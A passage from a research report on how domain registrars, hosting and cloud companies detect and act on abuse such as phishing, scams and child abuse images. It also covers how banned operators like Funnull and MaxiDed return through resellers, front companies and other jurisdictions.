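| Newfold | 2.5 million | 3.9% |
| Tucows | 2.7 million | 3.0% |

GoDaddy is among the top five because of its size. Gname and Newfold sold about the same number of domains, but the share that was blocklisted was ten times as high for Gname. Gname, Dynadot and NameSilo together sold 12 per cent of new domains and about a third of the blocklisted ones.

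A domain ending can grow rapidly without attracting much abuse. The .xyz ending added 7.2 million domains in 2025, and only 3.8 per cent of them were malicious and blocklisted. Interisle could not tell how the .xyz registry kept the share this low.

Such concentration should make enforcement easier, because ICANN can reach much of the abuse through a few companies. ICANN is now auditing the registrars with the highest concentrations of reported abuse. How much this reduces abuse depends on whether those registrars' criminal customers give up or go elsewhere.

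### Does verification cut abuse or move it?

Comparing sellers can't show whether binding duties have reduced abuse, because abusers can switch sellers. In a hypothetical case, two registrars each sell 1,000 phishing domains, and one begins to check its customers' identities. If buyers of 630 domains move to the other registrar, the strict one sells 370 and the lax one 1,630. A researcher who compared the two would find 77 per cent fewer phishing domains at the strict one, although the total is still 2,000.

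In 2009, the registry for China's .cn domain began to demand formal documents from people who registered domains. Spam domains under .cn fell sharply, but the spammers switched to other domain endings, according to earlier research summarised by Nosyk and colleagues. The minimum price also rose from about 15 cents to 10 dollars, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the documents. The fall did not last. ICANN notes that .cn still verifies identity but remains among the most abused endings, whereas Denmark's .dk also verifies identity and reports little abuse. ICANN takes this contrast as evidence that the quality of the checks matters. Criminals can get past a weak check with stolen or borrowed documents.

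The end of Freenom's free domains is a test of whether charging for domains, rather than checking buyers' identities, reduces abuse. Freenom gave away names under five country-code endings, including .tk and .ml. One study that Nosyk and colleagues cite ranked all five among the ten most abused country-code endings. Freenom stopped handing out new names in early 2023, while Meta was suing it. The INFERMAL sample begins that August, and by then phishers were buying domains elsewhere. Nearly half of the domains in the sample cost 2 dollars or less, and the most common combination of ending and seller was .top at NameSilo. Losing free domains therefore raised phishers' costs by a dollar or two per domain, which is little compared with what a successful phishing page can earn. The sample cannot show whether some of Freenom's users gave up, because it has no data from before the free domains ended.

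A rule that covers a whole market leaves abusers fewer sellers to move to. Article 28 of NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data and have procedures to verify it. Under the directive, they should verify at least one way of contacting the customer, such as an email address, which is a much weaker check than proving who the customer is. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, so the INFERMAL data, which end in January 2024, cannot show its effect.

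Of the 31 registrars in the study, 26 already made the simplest check by sending a confirmation email before purchase, but only six checked that a phone number worked. ICANN's rules give registrars up to 15 days after registration to verify contact details, and most phishing attacks are over by then. The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) is pressing ICANN to reconsider that limit.

### The next duty: checking associated domains

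ICANN's *Final Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) recommended new rules on API access for new customers and on checking a confirmed abuser's other domains, which the 2024 amendments do not require. It did not propose rules on price, because ICANN has no power to make policy on pricing.

In December 2025, the council of the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, chose to begin with associated domains and postponed work on APIs, the feature with the largest estimate in INFERMAL. That work may draw on a NetBeacon Institute proposal to restrict new accounts until they have built up a good record, which would not require registrars to verify customers' identities.

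The working group published the GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) on 18 August, with eight preliminary recommendations. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* explains that a registrar with actionable evidence against one domain would have to investigate others linked to the same customer. By May the group was leaning towards a flexible duty, according to the GAC. A registrar would have to start promptly, looking for links through whatever account details, technical data or patterns of behaviour it could reasonably obtain.

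The group disagreed about what to do for customers whom a check wrongly implicates. At a meeting recorded in the GNSO's *DNS Abuse PDP1-May11* (2026), a speaker reported that governments thought remedies were outside the group's task, while others thought the existing contract already covered them. A vague duty would also be hard to enforce, because ICANN would have to prove that a registrar's search had been unreasonable.

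Criminals can also split a batch of domains between registrars. Interisle found that Funnull registered the names from 00044.pink to 00099.pink through three registrars on 28 September 2024. Under the proposed duty, each of the three would search only its own customers' domains. The .pink registry could see the whole sequence, but the proposal places the duty on registrars.

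## How do hosting and cloud companies learn of abuse, and what makes them act?

Suspending a domain name leaves the site's files on the host's server. The host has to learn of the abuse before it can remove the files, and it often knows less about what happens on its machines than outsiders assume.

### What the provider can see

An ordinary web host keeps many customers' sites on a server it runs itself, so its staff and software can read the files. Cloud companies such as AWS and Microsoft also rent out virtual machines, which are parts of a large computer that each behave like a separate one. The customer chooses the software, controls the passwords and can encrypt whatever the machine stores. The cloud company knows who opened the account, which card pays for it, how many machines are running, how much traffic they send and where it goes, but it doesn't normally see what they compute.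 It also usually promises not to look at stored data except to run the service or comply with the law, because hospitals and banks are unlikely to rent machines from a company that reads their files. When newspapers reported in 2025 that an Israeli military unit kept intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft investigated using its own business records and did not open the unit's files.

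*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) uses a rare source: the internal records of a hosting company, which Dutch investigators copied in a raid in 2020. Police and the industry had long accused the unnamed company, which had its own data centre in the Netherlands, of tolerating abuse. Its database held customers' personal and billing details, a log of changes to every machine, and 2.35 million tickets (messages from customers and outsiders). The researchers could trace 86 per cent of the abuse reports to the customer who had the reported address at the time. Tying a report to a customer, one of the five steps from rule to effect, is therefore seldom the obstacle at a host that owns its machines, except where resellers are involved, as is also true for registrars.

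### From sign-up to suspension

Screening at sign-up is the only check that comes before any harm. A host can test whether the customer's card and phone number work, and whether the customer resembles one it has already banned. M3AAWG, an industry group, publishes voluntary guidance on abuse that advises hosts to vet new customers. Barker, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material*, examined 93 file-hosting services, which store a file for anyone and return a link to share. All 93 had at some time held images of child abuse. Only 55 required an account for uploads, and the researchers opened every account they needed without giving any details that the service could verify. They had no comparison group of services with no history of abuse images, so they can't show that anonymous accounts attract offenders, but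 a service that doesn't know who its customers are will struggle to keep banned ones out.

Once a customer is active, software can monitor for signs of abuse. The Dutch host's monitoring detected denial-of-service attacks, in which a server floods someone else's site with traffic to overwhelm it, because the floods also harmed the host's own network. Barker and colleagues recommend that services also compare each uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, so that a match is blocked before anyone else can open it. This method misses new images and works only on files the provider can read, so it is of little use to a company that rents out machines with encrypted disks.

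A hosting company that searches for abuse itself may need few complaints to find it. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (2016), Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people whose work involved removing criminal websites. One, who worked at a hosting company, said the company rarely received takedown requests because it removed most offending sites, usually phishing pages, under its own acceptable use policy. This is one company's own account, without figures, but it shows that a policy can work without outside pressure when the provider can read the pages and chooses to look.

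Most of what is known about how hosts learn of abuse concerns complaints from outside. The Dutch host received 1,309,540 abuse reports between August 2011 and September 2020, about 390 a day, while fewer than five people dealt with its customers. Many of the reports came from software. At least 57,562 came from Fail2Ban, which blocks a computer after repeated failed log-ins and can complain to the company hosting that computer. Another system sent the same complaint every 15 seconds for as long as an attack lasted. One spamming customer prompted 1,575 automated reports in a day.

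Somebody then has to decide which reports are true and which are urgent. M3AAWG ranks child abuse images as critical, followed by attacks in progress and the servers that control botnets (networks of hijacked computers), then malware and phishing, then spam. Automatic flags also need checking. The security institute AV-TEST flagged 5,725,959 web addresses as potential phishing between June 2024 and March 2026 because they were on a blocklist or had suspicious code. It then compared a screenshot of each page with known phishing pages and confirmed 278,332, or 4.9 per cent. The others were not all harmless, since a phishing page may close before the check or imitate a brand missing from the reference set. But a flag alone is weak grounds for suspension, as is a blocklist entry for a domain.

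Finally, the host can ignore the report, pass it to the customer and wait, help the customer fix the problem, suspend the server or end the contract. Passing it on is often reasonable because the customer may be a victim too. A takedown company interviewed by Hutchings and colleagues said that about 80 per cent of phishing pages sat on hacked sites. The Dutch host usually gave customers between 6 and 24 hours to deal with a serious report. Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers whose contracts it ended for abuse in nine years, all of them over denial-of-service attacks.

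### Where hosted abuse is concentrated

AV-TEST counts malicious addresses for topDNS, a project of eco, a German association of internet companies. Lückel and Steffen (2026) report in *What The topDNS Dataset Reveals About DNS Abuse* that AV-TEST found 774,368 addresses serving malware in March 2026. The count had reached nearly 2.9 million in December 2025, largely because of activity at a single provider. In March, 50 networks carried 778,453 malicious addresses of all kinds, about 95 per cent of which served malware. By these figures, those networks held roughly 95 per cent of all the malware addresses AV-TEST counted that month.

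Many of the largest networks belong to cloud companies, hosts and content delivery networks. Lückel and Steffen argue that high abuse counts on these networks often show where attackers can most easily rent machines, and are not proof of negligence. Steffen works for eco, which represents the industry, so he has reason to take this view, but the argument is sound, if incomplete. A fair comparison would have to allow for size, as with registrars, and show how long each malicious address stayed up after someone reported it.

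### Phishing and child abuse images in 2008

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) provides the classic measurements of how long illegal sites stay up. Moore and Clayton compared several kinds of site and looked at who was trying to get each kind removed.

| Type of site | Sites | Mean life | Median life | Who sought removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free hosting, known to the imitated company | 240 | 4 hours | 0 hours | The company |
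| Phishing on free hosting, missed by the company | 155 | 115 hours | 29 hours | Not the company |
| Fake escrow agents, which take buyers' money | 696 | 222 hours | 25 hours | Volunteers |
| Recruitment of people to pass on stolen money | 67 | 308 hours | 188 hours | Volunteers, as a low priority |
| Child abuse images | 2,585 | 719 hours | 288 hours | Hotlines and police |
| Illegal pharmacies on hijacked computers | 82 | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours | Apparently nobody |

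A median of zero means that most of the sites were gone before the researchers' first visit. All the phishing sites in the table imitated one online company with two well-known brands. No law specified what the company's takedown notices had to contain or punished hosts that ignored them, yet the sites it knew about lasted about four hours on average, compared with almost five days for those it had missed. Child abuse images were illegal almost everywhere, but half of the sites hosting them were still up after 12 days.

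Moore and Clayton conclude that the complainant's motivation matters more than the law or the criminal's technique. A bank or shop loses money and trust every hour that a copy of its site stays up, so it complains at once and keeps complaining. The pharmacies support this explanation. They used "fast-flux" hosting, which relays traffic through hijacked computers and keeps changing their addresses, so only a registrar can stop the site. The pharmacies stayed up 14 times as long as phishing sites on the same kind of network, which lasted 96 hours on average.

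Sites that recruit people to move stolen money are a further test of what makes hosts act, because they harm banks in general rather than any one bank. In October 2007 criminals put up seven such sites in the name of a real firm, Draper Investment. All seven disappeared together within 62 hours, apparently because the firm complained. Eight days later the same design reappeared under the name of a company that did not exist, and the 12 sites using that name lasted nine days on average.

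These comparisons are not experiments, and the phishing sites that the company missed may have been obscure ones that a host would also be slower to notice. Differences between sites are less likely to explain the slow removal of child abuse images, because the same organisation got different results in different countries. The UK's Internet Watch Foundation, which takes reports of such images from the public, contacted British hosts directly and said they removed the images within 48 hours. It would not contact hosts abroad, where 99.8 per cent of the sites were, although banks and takedown companies did not think they needed permission to do so. Instead, it passed those reports to the police and to foreign hotlines, which had their own priorities and jurisdictions. In the United States, which had about half the sites, the hotline sent notices only to its member companies, as Clayton explains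 in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites*.

These practices date from 2008. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, where Barker and colleagues work, now searches for child abuse images worldwide and sends notices directly to the companies that hold them. Between 2018 and 2020 it found 5.4 million images and wrote to more than 760 providers. Nearly half the images were on a file-hosting service run by Free, a large French telecoms company, which seldom responded. In 2021 the Centre published a report about this, and newspapers around the world covered it. Within days, Free deleted every file the Centre had reported and limited uploads to registered customers of its internet service.

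This account comes from the complainant, but it suggests that Moore and Clayton's explanation is incomplete. The Centre was highly motivated and sent notices for years, but Free acted when its inaction became publicly embarrassing. Some services may also have a financial reason to delay. Of the 93 file hosts that Barker and colleagues examined, 83 per cent sold premium accounts and 70 per cent carried advertisements, so traffic to illegal files could earn them money.

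### Complainants who can hurt the host

Bijmans and colleagues searched the Dutch host's records for a message to the customer about each reported problem, and found one for 2.6 per cent of reports (34,240).

| Type of abuse | Reports | Share passed to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% |
| Botnet control and denial-of-service attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% |
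| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% |
| Scanning for weak computers, spam in comments | 68,546 | 3.9% |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% |

The overall rate mostly reflects the million copyright complaints, and would be 9.7 per cent without them. The rate also counts messages to customers rather than removals, and a customer could ignore a message. However, the researchers could not match a third of the company's messages to any report, so the company may have responded to more reports than the table shows.

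Spam ranks low in the industry's guidance, but the host acted on it more than twice as often as on malware and phishing. The reason was Spamhaus, whose blocklist many email providers use. Spamhaus first lists the address that sends spam. If the host does nothing, Spamhaus extends the listing to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the whole network, so innocent customers can't send email either. In December 2011 the host accused one customer of ignoring the listings until they covered the entire network, and complained that "thousands of people can't email because of you". The host passed on 60 per cent of Spamhaus's spam reports and 84 per cent of its botnet reports. It also took notice of complaints from Level 3, a network that carried its traffic and could have cut it off.

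The same pattern appears in copyright complaints. NetResult, a firm that sent removal notices for rights holders, filed 126,085 reports, and the host passed on 411. The host took BREIN, the Dutch copyright watchdog, much more seriously because BREIN could take it to court. Cloudflare forwarded the host more than 30,000 copyright complaints about sites behind its relay. The host told the customer if the complaint originally came from BREIN, but ignored many other complainants. Forwarding a complaint therefore achieves little if the host doesn't fear whoever made it.

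Government pressure had a similar effect on how the company handled reports of child abuse images. It passed on 66 per cent of them in 2019 and 85 per cent in 2020, when the Dutch justice ministry was pressing hosts with bad reputations to improve. The company also opened a web page for removal requests and acted on 94 per cent of the reports it received there. But these rates are probably too high. Most of the emailed reports from CyberTip, a Canadian hotline, seem to be missing from the count, perhaps because staff deleted them. CyberTip kept sending reports by email, and the company answered with more than 38,000 automatic replies telling it to use the web page, which is four times the number of child abuse reports in the whole study.

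One company with a bad reputation can't represent hosts in general, and an honest host would presumably act on many more reports. Its records are still useful because it did as little as it could, so whatever made it act is likely to work on other hosts that don't care about abuse. It usually acted in response to a threat to its network, its connections or its legal position. Its acceptable use policy would have been the same for the complaints it ignored, so the policy probably doesn't explain why it acted on others.

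### Fifty pictures on X

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, compared the effect of a company's own rule with that of a legal duty at X, formerly Twitter. X hosts what its users post, so it can see those posts. The researchers used an image generator to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and ran face-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, 50 posts in all. They then complained to X about each post separately, in the name of the woman it showed.

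The researchers reported 25 posts, from five of the accounts, through X's form for non-consensual nudity. X's policy forbids such pictures, including faked ones, and threatens the original poster with permanent suspension. They reported the other 25 through X's copyright form, which rests on a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). In both kinds of report, they asked X to remove the picture immediately and said that the woman had not consented to the post. In the copyright reports they also said that she owned the copyright, and in the nudity reports that she was the person in the photo.

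X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement, taking 20.3 hours on average and never more than 25. It temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In the three weeks that the researchers watched, it removed none of the 25 pictures reported under its nudity policy, did not answer the reports, and took no action against the accounts.

The test may have captured only about five copyright decisions, not 25, because X handled the complaints in batches and removed all the pictures of each woman within minutes of each other. The posts averaged only eight views, and X might respond faster to a picture that is spreading. The copyright message also had to be longer, because X had rejected a short version in a trial run. Perhaps most importantly, the nudity form asks for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, so X may respond better to a real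 victim who can provide it.

Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two results, and X was clearly able to remove a picture within a day. For copyright, the law gives it a reason to do so. Under the DMCA, a company that doesn't promptly remove material after a valid notice risks losing its protection from liability for users' copyright breaches. The complaints about nudity relied on X's own policy, which it could choose whether to enforce. Another US law, Section 230, shields companies from most other liability for what users post, so in 2024 X risked little by ignoring such a complaint.

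A legal duty of this kind also leads companies to remove too much. Moore and Clayton describe a Dutch experiment from 2004 in which researchers put an out-of-copyright text from 1871 on ten hosts and then sent them false copyright complaints. Seven of the ten removed it, taking between three hours and three days. X did not establish who owned the pictures either, and it acted quickly partly because it took the complainant's word.

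### How far a legal duty reaches

X removed 25 pictures in a day under the DMCA, but that result does not extend to smaller companies. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, tracked 70,502 web addresses that people had reported under the same law for showing intimate images without consent. Website hosts had removed only 4 per cent after 48 hours, and fewer than half after 60 days. Most of the complaints came from performers whose commercial work others had copied, so the figures are weaker evidence about private victims.

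X is an American company and could lose a great deal in an American court. Many of the reported addresses were on small sites, and some sites are outside the United States. When a customer asked the Dutch host in 2016 whether streaming sports events would cause trouble under the DMCA, it replied, "DMCA is USA law. We are not in the USA." By contrast, hosts act on phishing within hours, although no statute requires them to. A legal duty therefore helps only if the host expects someone to enforce it, and a host may act without one if it has another reason.

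The United States has since enacted the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up a procedure. If the pictures in the X experiment had shown real women, a company that left them up for three weeks would now be breaking the law as well as neglecting its own policy. A repeat of the experiment would show whether complaints about nudity now work as well as complaints about copyright. The removal duty applies mainly to sites where users post material, not to the companies that rent servers to those sites.

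The Act may have had an effect even before it came into force. MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for faked sexual images, closed a week after it became clear that the bill would pass (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In their study of three forums where people share such material, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the law and the closure as a single event. This is sensible because the two came so close together, but it means that changes on those forums can't be credited to the law alone.

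### What a useful report contains

Honest hosts and site owners may fail to act because a report doesn't tell them what is wrong. Vasek and Moore (2012) tested this in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* on websites that were spreading malware in autumn 2011. Some of the affected parties got a notice detailing the infection, some got a minimal notice, and others got none.

| | Cleaned within one day | Cleaned within 16 days |
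|---|---|---|
| Detailed notice | 32% | 62% |
| No notice | 13% | 45% |

Minimal notices worked about as well as none. A detailed notice raised the share of clean sites by 19 percentage points on the first day and by 17 points after 16 days, so nearly all of its benefit came on the first day. About three-quarters of the sites that were clean 16 days after a detailed notice would therefore have been clean anyway, and a host that credited reporting with every cleanup would overstate its effect almost fourfold. A second notice from another source made no difference.

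A later experiment tested whether the sender's reputation matters. In the winter of 2014 to 2015, researchers sent hosts and owners of hacked websites 480 detailed reports from an unknown individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. A control group of infected sites got no report. Detailed reports again led to more cleaning, but the researchers found no evidence that reports from reputable senders worked better than those from the unknown individual.

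Differences in the senders and recipients can explain why this seems to contradict the Dutch host's records, in which the sender mattered a great deal. Spamhaus has power over a host because it can block the host's email, which a university can't do, however good its reputation. The owner of a hacked site usually wants it clean and needs to know where the problem is, while the Dutch host often knew about a problem and preferred to keep the customer.

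Good evidence may have helped even with this host. It forwarded 72 per cent of phishing reports from Netcraft and 54 per cent of those from PhishLabs, two security firms that check each page and describe it in detail. It rarely acted on Fail2Ban's automatic complaints. Bijmans and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the quality of the reports. Netcraft also rechecks each page to see whether it has been removed, so its results may be due as much to persistence as to evidence.

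Hutchings and colleagues found that takedown companies got faster service by adapting their reports to each provider. Some providers wanted a ticket in their own system, others wanted an encrypted list of addresses, and at least one expected a phone call in Mandarin. The police officers interviewed for the study generally used one standard form.

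## How do banned customers return through resellers, false accounts and other countries?

When a host closes an account after a good abuse report, the customer can usually open another. Some banned customers sign up again under an invented or stolen identity. Others buy through a reseller, which hides them from the original provider. They can also use bulletproof hosting, whose sellers promise to ignore or outlast abuse complaints. A hosting company that has lost its suppliers or come under sanctions may reappear under a new name, often in another country. The best-documented offenders have combined several of these methods.

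### Funnull's cloud accounts

Funnull, the bulk buyer of .LOAN and .PINK domains, is a content delivery network based in the Philippines. It obtained internet addresses from large cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and used them to relay traffic to its clients' sites, which included fake investment platforms, gambling sites and imitations of luxury shops.

*Infrastructure Laundering*, a January 2025 report by the security company Silent Push, counts more than 1,200 IP addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two companies had shut down nearly all of them, most within a few weeks and some within days. But this did not keep Funnull out. New addresses appeared every few weeks, and in December 2024 nearly 40 per cent of the addresses in Funnull's network still belonged to Amazon or Microsoft. The count doesn't show how many times the companies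 banned Funnull, because one account can rent many addresses.

Losing an IP address did little harm to the sites Funnull served. Funnull sent visitors through a few of its own domain names, which pointed to whichever addresses it held at the time. When a cloud company closed an address, Funnull could point the domain name to another and keep the site up.

The same arrangement made Funnull easy to follow, because looking up those few domain names returned its current IP addresses. Silent Push asks why the cloud companies didn't find new accounts this way as they opened. It also concedes that the companies would have found it hard to see that the accounts were linked. Intermediaries, whom it calls "IP mules", opened or acquired the accounts, so each seemed to have a different owner, much as transaction laundering hides one merchant behind another's card account. Silent Push believes that, apart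 from shared payment or contact details, the domain names were the only sign that the accounts belonged together.

Amazon replied that it had been suspending these accounts before it saw the report, and that the researchers had never used its abuse form. It denied profiting from Funnull, which it said used "fraudulent methods to temporarily acquire infrastructure, for which it never actually pays". Microsoft told KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a cybercrime news site, that it enforces its acceptable use policy when it detects violations. Zach Edwards of Silent Push was surprised that Amazon could catch the activity more than 1,200 times without connecting the addresses to a single network.

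If Amazon is right, it had good reason to stop Funnull and still couldn't keep it out. Its account also implies that losing a server did Funnull very little harm, because a customer who never pays for a server loses only the effort of getting another. Richard Hummel of the security company NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that denial-of-service attackers who lose a cloud account "will just spin up a new one", and that an hour's use may be enough. Investment scams run for longer, so frequent interruptions would normally hurt them more, but Funnull found a way around the interruptions.

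Silent Push and Amazon also disagree about whether criminals are harder to block when they use a big cloud provider. Silent Push argues that a company can block a small criminal host entirely, but can't block Amazon without losing access to thousands of legitimate sites. Amazon says its addresses are no harder to block than anyone else's. That is true of a single address, but Amazon may reassign that address to an honest customer soon after removing Funnull, so a defender has to keep removing old blocks as well as adding new ones.

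### What the sanctions changed

On 29 May 2025 the United States sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. The U.S. Department of the Treasury linked Funnull to most of the virtual-currency investment scam sites reported to the FBI (*Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*). American victims reported losing over $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each. The Treasury says that Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from cloud companies around the world, so it may have paid some suppliers and cheated others.

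Sanctions go further than an acceptable use policy because they generally forbid American companies to do any business with a listed party. The government can fine a company that breaks this rule, even unknowingly.

Five weeks later, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Liu still had accounts at several American technology companies, some under nicknames listed in the sanctions notice. LinkedIn deleted his profile within hours of a reporter's question, and Meta removed his account and pages. GitHub, where programmers share code, had locked some of his accounts but left the code available, as its policy allows. His PayPal account still worked, and PayPal responded with a general statement about its efforts against financial crime.

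These were personal accounts, some long unused, so they provide little evidence about the servers that ran the scams. Still, the companies had missed a customer who had barely tried to hide. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told the site that banks have established ways to check customers against sanctions lists, but technology companies may be less thorough, especially with free accounts.

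Funnull also kept buying. Interisle found that it registered thousands more .LOAN domains after the sanctions, including large sets at American registrars.

According to Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026), the group behind Funnull was exploiting accounts at Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft by April 2026. It was also selling its services through front companies under other names. One of them, Bole CDN, claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015, but its domain dated from March 2025. The rebranding had therefore begun at least two months before the sanctions. The group had also replaced its nine stable routing domains with more than 175 random ones, which made its addresses much harder to trace.

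Some signs suggest that the cloud companies became faster at removing banned customers. Silent Push followed one routing domain that used addresses from nearly 40 networks during 2025, each typically lasting about a month. Some Amazon addresses had previously lasted several months. But one of those long stays lasted seven consecutive months in 2025, when Amazon already knew about Funnull.

Many of the group's sites now block visitors from the United States, which Silent Push sees as a way to hide from American investigators. The group has also expanded into Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets. Because the block makes the sites less dangerous to Americans, the sanctions may have shifted some of the harm to other countries, but there are no reliable figures for the total harm before and after. Silent Push's figure for the group, $300 million in reported losses a day, is probably a mistake.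 It would come to about $110 billion a year, while the FBI's figure for all cryptocurrency investment scams reported in 2024 was $5.8 billion.

### From McColo to resellers

Bulletproof hosting dates from the mid-2000s, according to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*. The early companies often ran their own networks, which made them easy to identify and cut off. McColo, for example, was a Californian host whose customers controlled several large spam botnets. On 11 November 2008, its two main internet providers cut it off after a journalist showed them evidence of what it hosted.

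Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, but by the second half of March 2009, Google's mail-filtering service was receiving as much spam as before the shutdown. If the volume climbed back steadily over the four months in between, the shutdown prevented about 40 days' worth of spam. That was a large benefit for little effort, but it did not last, because the hijacked computers that sent the spam still existed and their controllers only needed new servers.

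This kind of pressure changed how bulletproof hosts worked. In *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017), Alrwais, Liao and colleagues studied hosts that had stopped running their own networks and become resellers for ordinary hosting companies. Their criminal clients shared a network with honest customers, so blocking the whole network would have cut off the honest customers too.

Alrwais and colleagues looked for these resellers in Whois, the public registers of who holds which internet addresses. A hosting company that assigns a block of addresses to a reseller can record the reseller there. The researchers collected 25 snapshots of the registers and a large archive of which domains had used which addresses. They compared known malicious blocks with mostly harmless ones and found 14 features that helped tell them apart, such as how quickly domains came and went. They trained software to recognise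 malicious blocks from these features.

In tests on the known examples, the software found 98 per cent of the malicious blocks, and 1.5 per cent of the blocks it flagged were harmless. The researchers applied a more cautious version to all the reseller blocks they had found over nine months, and it flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks. Spamhaus's hand-compiled list of such blocks had only 101 entries in that period. The true number of malicious blocks is uncertain, because false alarms may be more common in the full registers than among the test examples.

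Alrwais and colleagues also tried to become resellers themselves, using an invented name and address and a working phone number. Two hosting companies gave them servers within days, for $79 and $215 a month. One checked the phone number with a text message, and the other called mostly to make a sales pitch. Two companies are too few to estimate how common such weak checks are. They add that many cheaper hosts leave abuse complaints to their resellers, so a complaint about a criminal reseller may be sent to that same reseller. Some malicious domains moved between blocks of internet addresses and lasted as long as 12 months.

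### MaxiDed's seized records

*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) draws on the records of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. The seized records went back to January 2011. MaxiDed ran a marketplace on which 14 outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies. It had no network of its own and kept 20 per cent of each sale. An offer listed the kinds of abuse that the merchant would tolerate. The merchant rented the server from the hosting company only after the customer had paid.

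The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but if those fifteen had been targeted, the merchants could have turned to hundreds of others. The merchants also had far more to sell than customers wanted, as customers bought only 3,066 of the 14,931 packages that openly allowed abuse, about a fifth.

Most of the suppliers probably didn't know whom they were serving. Noroozian and colleagues sampled servers at 22 reputable suppliers and found that Whois recorded a downstream customer for only 24 per cent of the servers. None of the records named MaxiDed. Alrwais and colleagues' method depends on such records, so it would have missed the other 76 per cent.

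The suppliers acted against some of the servers. MaxiDed sorted its packages by the abuse they allowed, and the researchers grouped these by risk.

| Riskiest use allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Ended early after complaints | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 15.7% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18.2% | 23 |
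| Chained relays and file-exchange servers | $55 | 90 days | 23.0% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, fake pharmacies, ignored copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 19.6% | 13 |
| Scanning for weak computers | $164 | 46 days | 15.4% | 3 |
| Faking the source of traffic, typically for denial-of-service attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19.2% | 6 |

Across the five groups that allowed abuse, suppliers ended about 20 per cent of the leases early, so about four in five servers ran at least until the customer's lease expired. Suppliers also ended nearly 16 per cent of leases early on servers sold without permission for abuse, partly because some customers abused those too.

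MaxiDed gave no refunds, so its customers bore the cost of a takedown. Those with the riskiest plans limited their losses by renting for shorter periods. A customer who lost six days on a server rented at 174 dollars a month lost about 35 dollars. With a 19 per cent chance of losing the server, the expected loss was less than 7 dollars per lease. Some customers also had to pay MaxiDed an "abuse fee", 300 dollars in one case, to get a server back. Even so, takedowns at this rate added little to customers' costs.

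### Where pressure could work

Noroozian and colleagues see more promise in putting pressure on MaxiDed's finances. MaxiDed had 6,782 paying customers, two-thirds of whom bought an abuse-tolerant server at some point. Over seven years it took in $3.4 million but made only about $280,000 in profit, before paying for staff and offices. They argue that with such thin margins, even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable.

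This argument is incomplete because the owners made most of their money from another business, DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child abuse images and ran on servers they obtained through MaxiDed. DepFile made a profit of nearly 4.4 million dollars and left MaxiDed with about 400,000 dollars in unpaid bills. The owners could therefore afford to run MaxiDed at a loss. It lost 306,000 dollars in 2017 and was still trading when the police arrived. Higher costs would be more likely to close a host whose owners have no such side business.

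There were fewer merchants than suppliers to act against, and two of the 14 merchants offered 89 per cent of the abuse-tolerant packages and made 70 per cent of the sales. (The paper's discussion puts their share of sales at 94 per cent, but its results give that figure for five merchants.) However, customers didn't know the merchants existed, and outsiders would have struggled to identify them before the police obtained the records. Closing MaxiDed probably didn't stop the merchants, since they could offer their servers on another marketplace.

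The evidence therefore favours pursuing the people who organise the trade, even though this is slow and requires police powers. An ordinary host that improves its enforcement will protect its own network, but the organisers can still use hundreds of other suppliers.

### Sanctions and new legal homes

Police need the cooperation of the country where a host's owners live. Hosts exploit this through jurisdiction shopping, and they can register in one country while keeping their servers in others. MaxiDed was registered in Dominica, but its servers were mostly in Moldova, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. When governments can't arrest the owners, they can still forbid their own companies to deal with them, as Western governments did with four hosts in 2025.

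| Host | Sanctions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, UK and Australia, 11 February 2025 | Dutch police took 127 servers offline within days; it is unclear whether the business resumed under another name |
| Stark Industries | EU, 20 May 2025 | A Dutch company took over its servers under a new brand at about the time of the sanctions |
| Aeza | US, 1 July 2025 | It began to move its addresses to Hypercore, a British-registered company, within three weeks |
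| Media Land | US, UK and Australia, 19 November 2025 | It is unclear whether it moved or changed its name |

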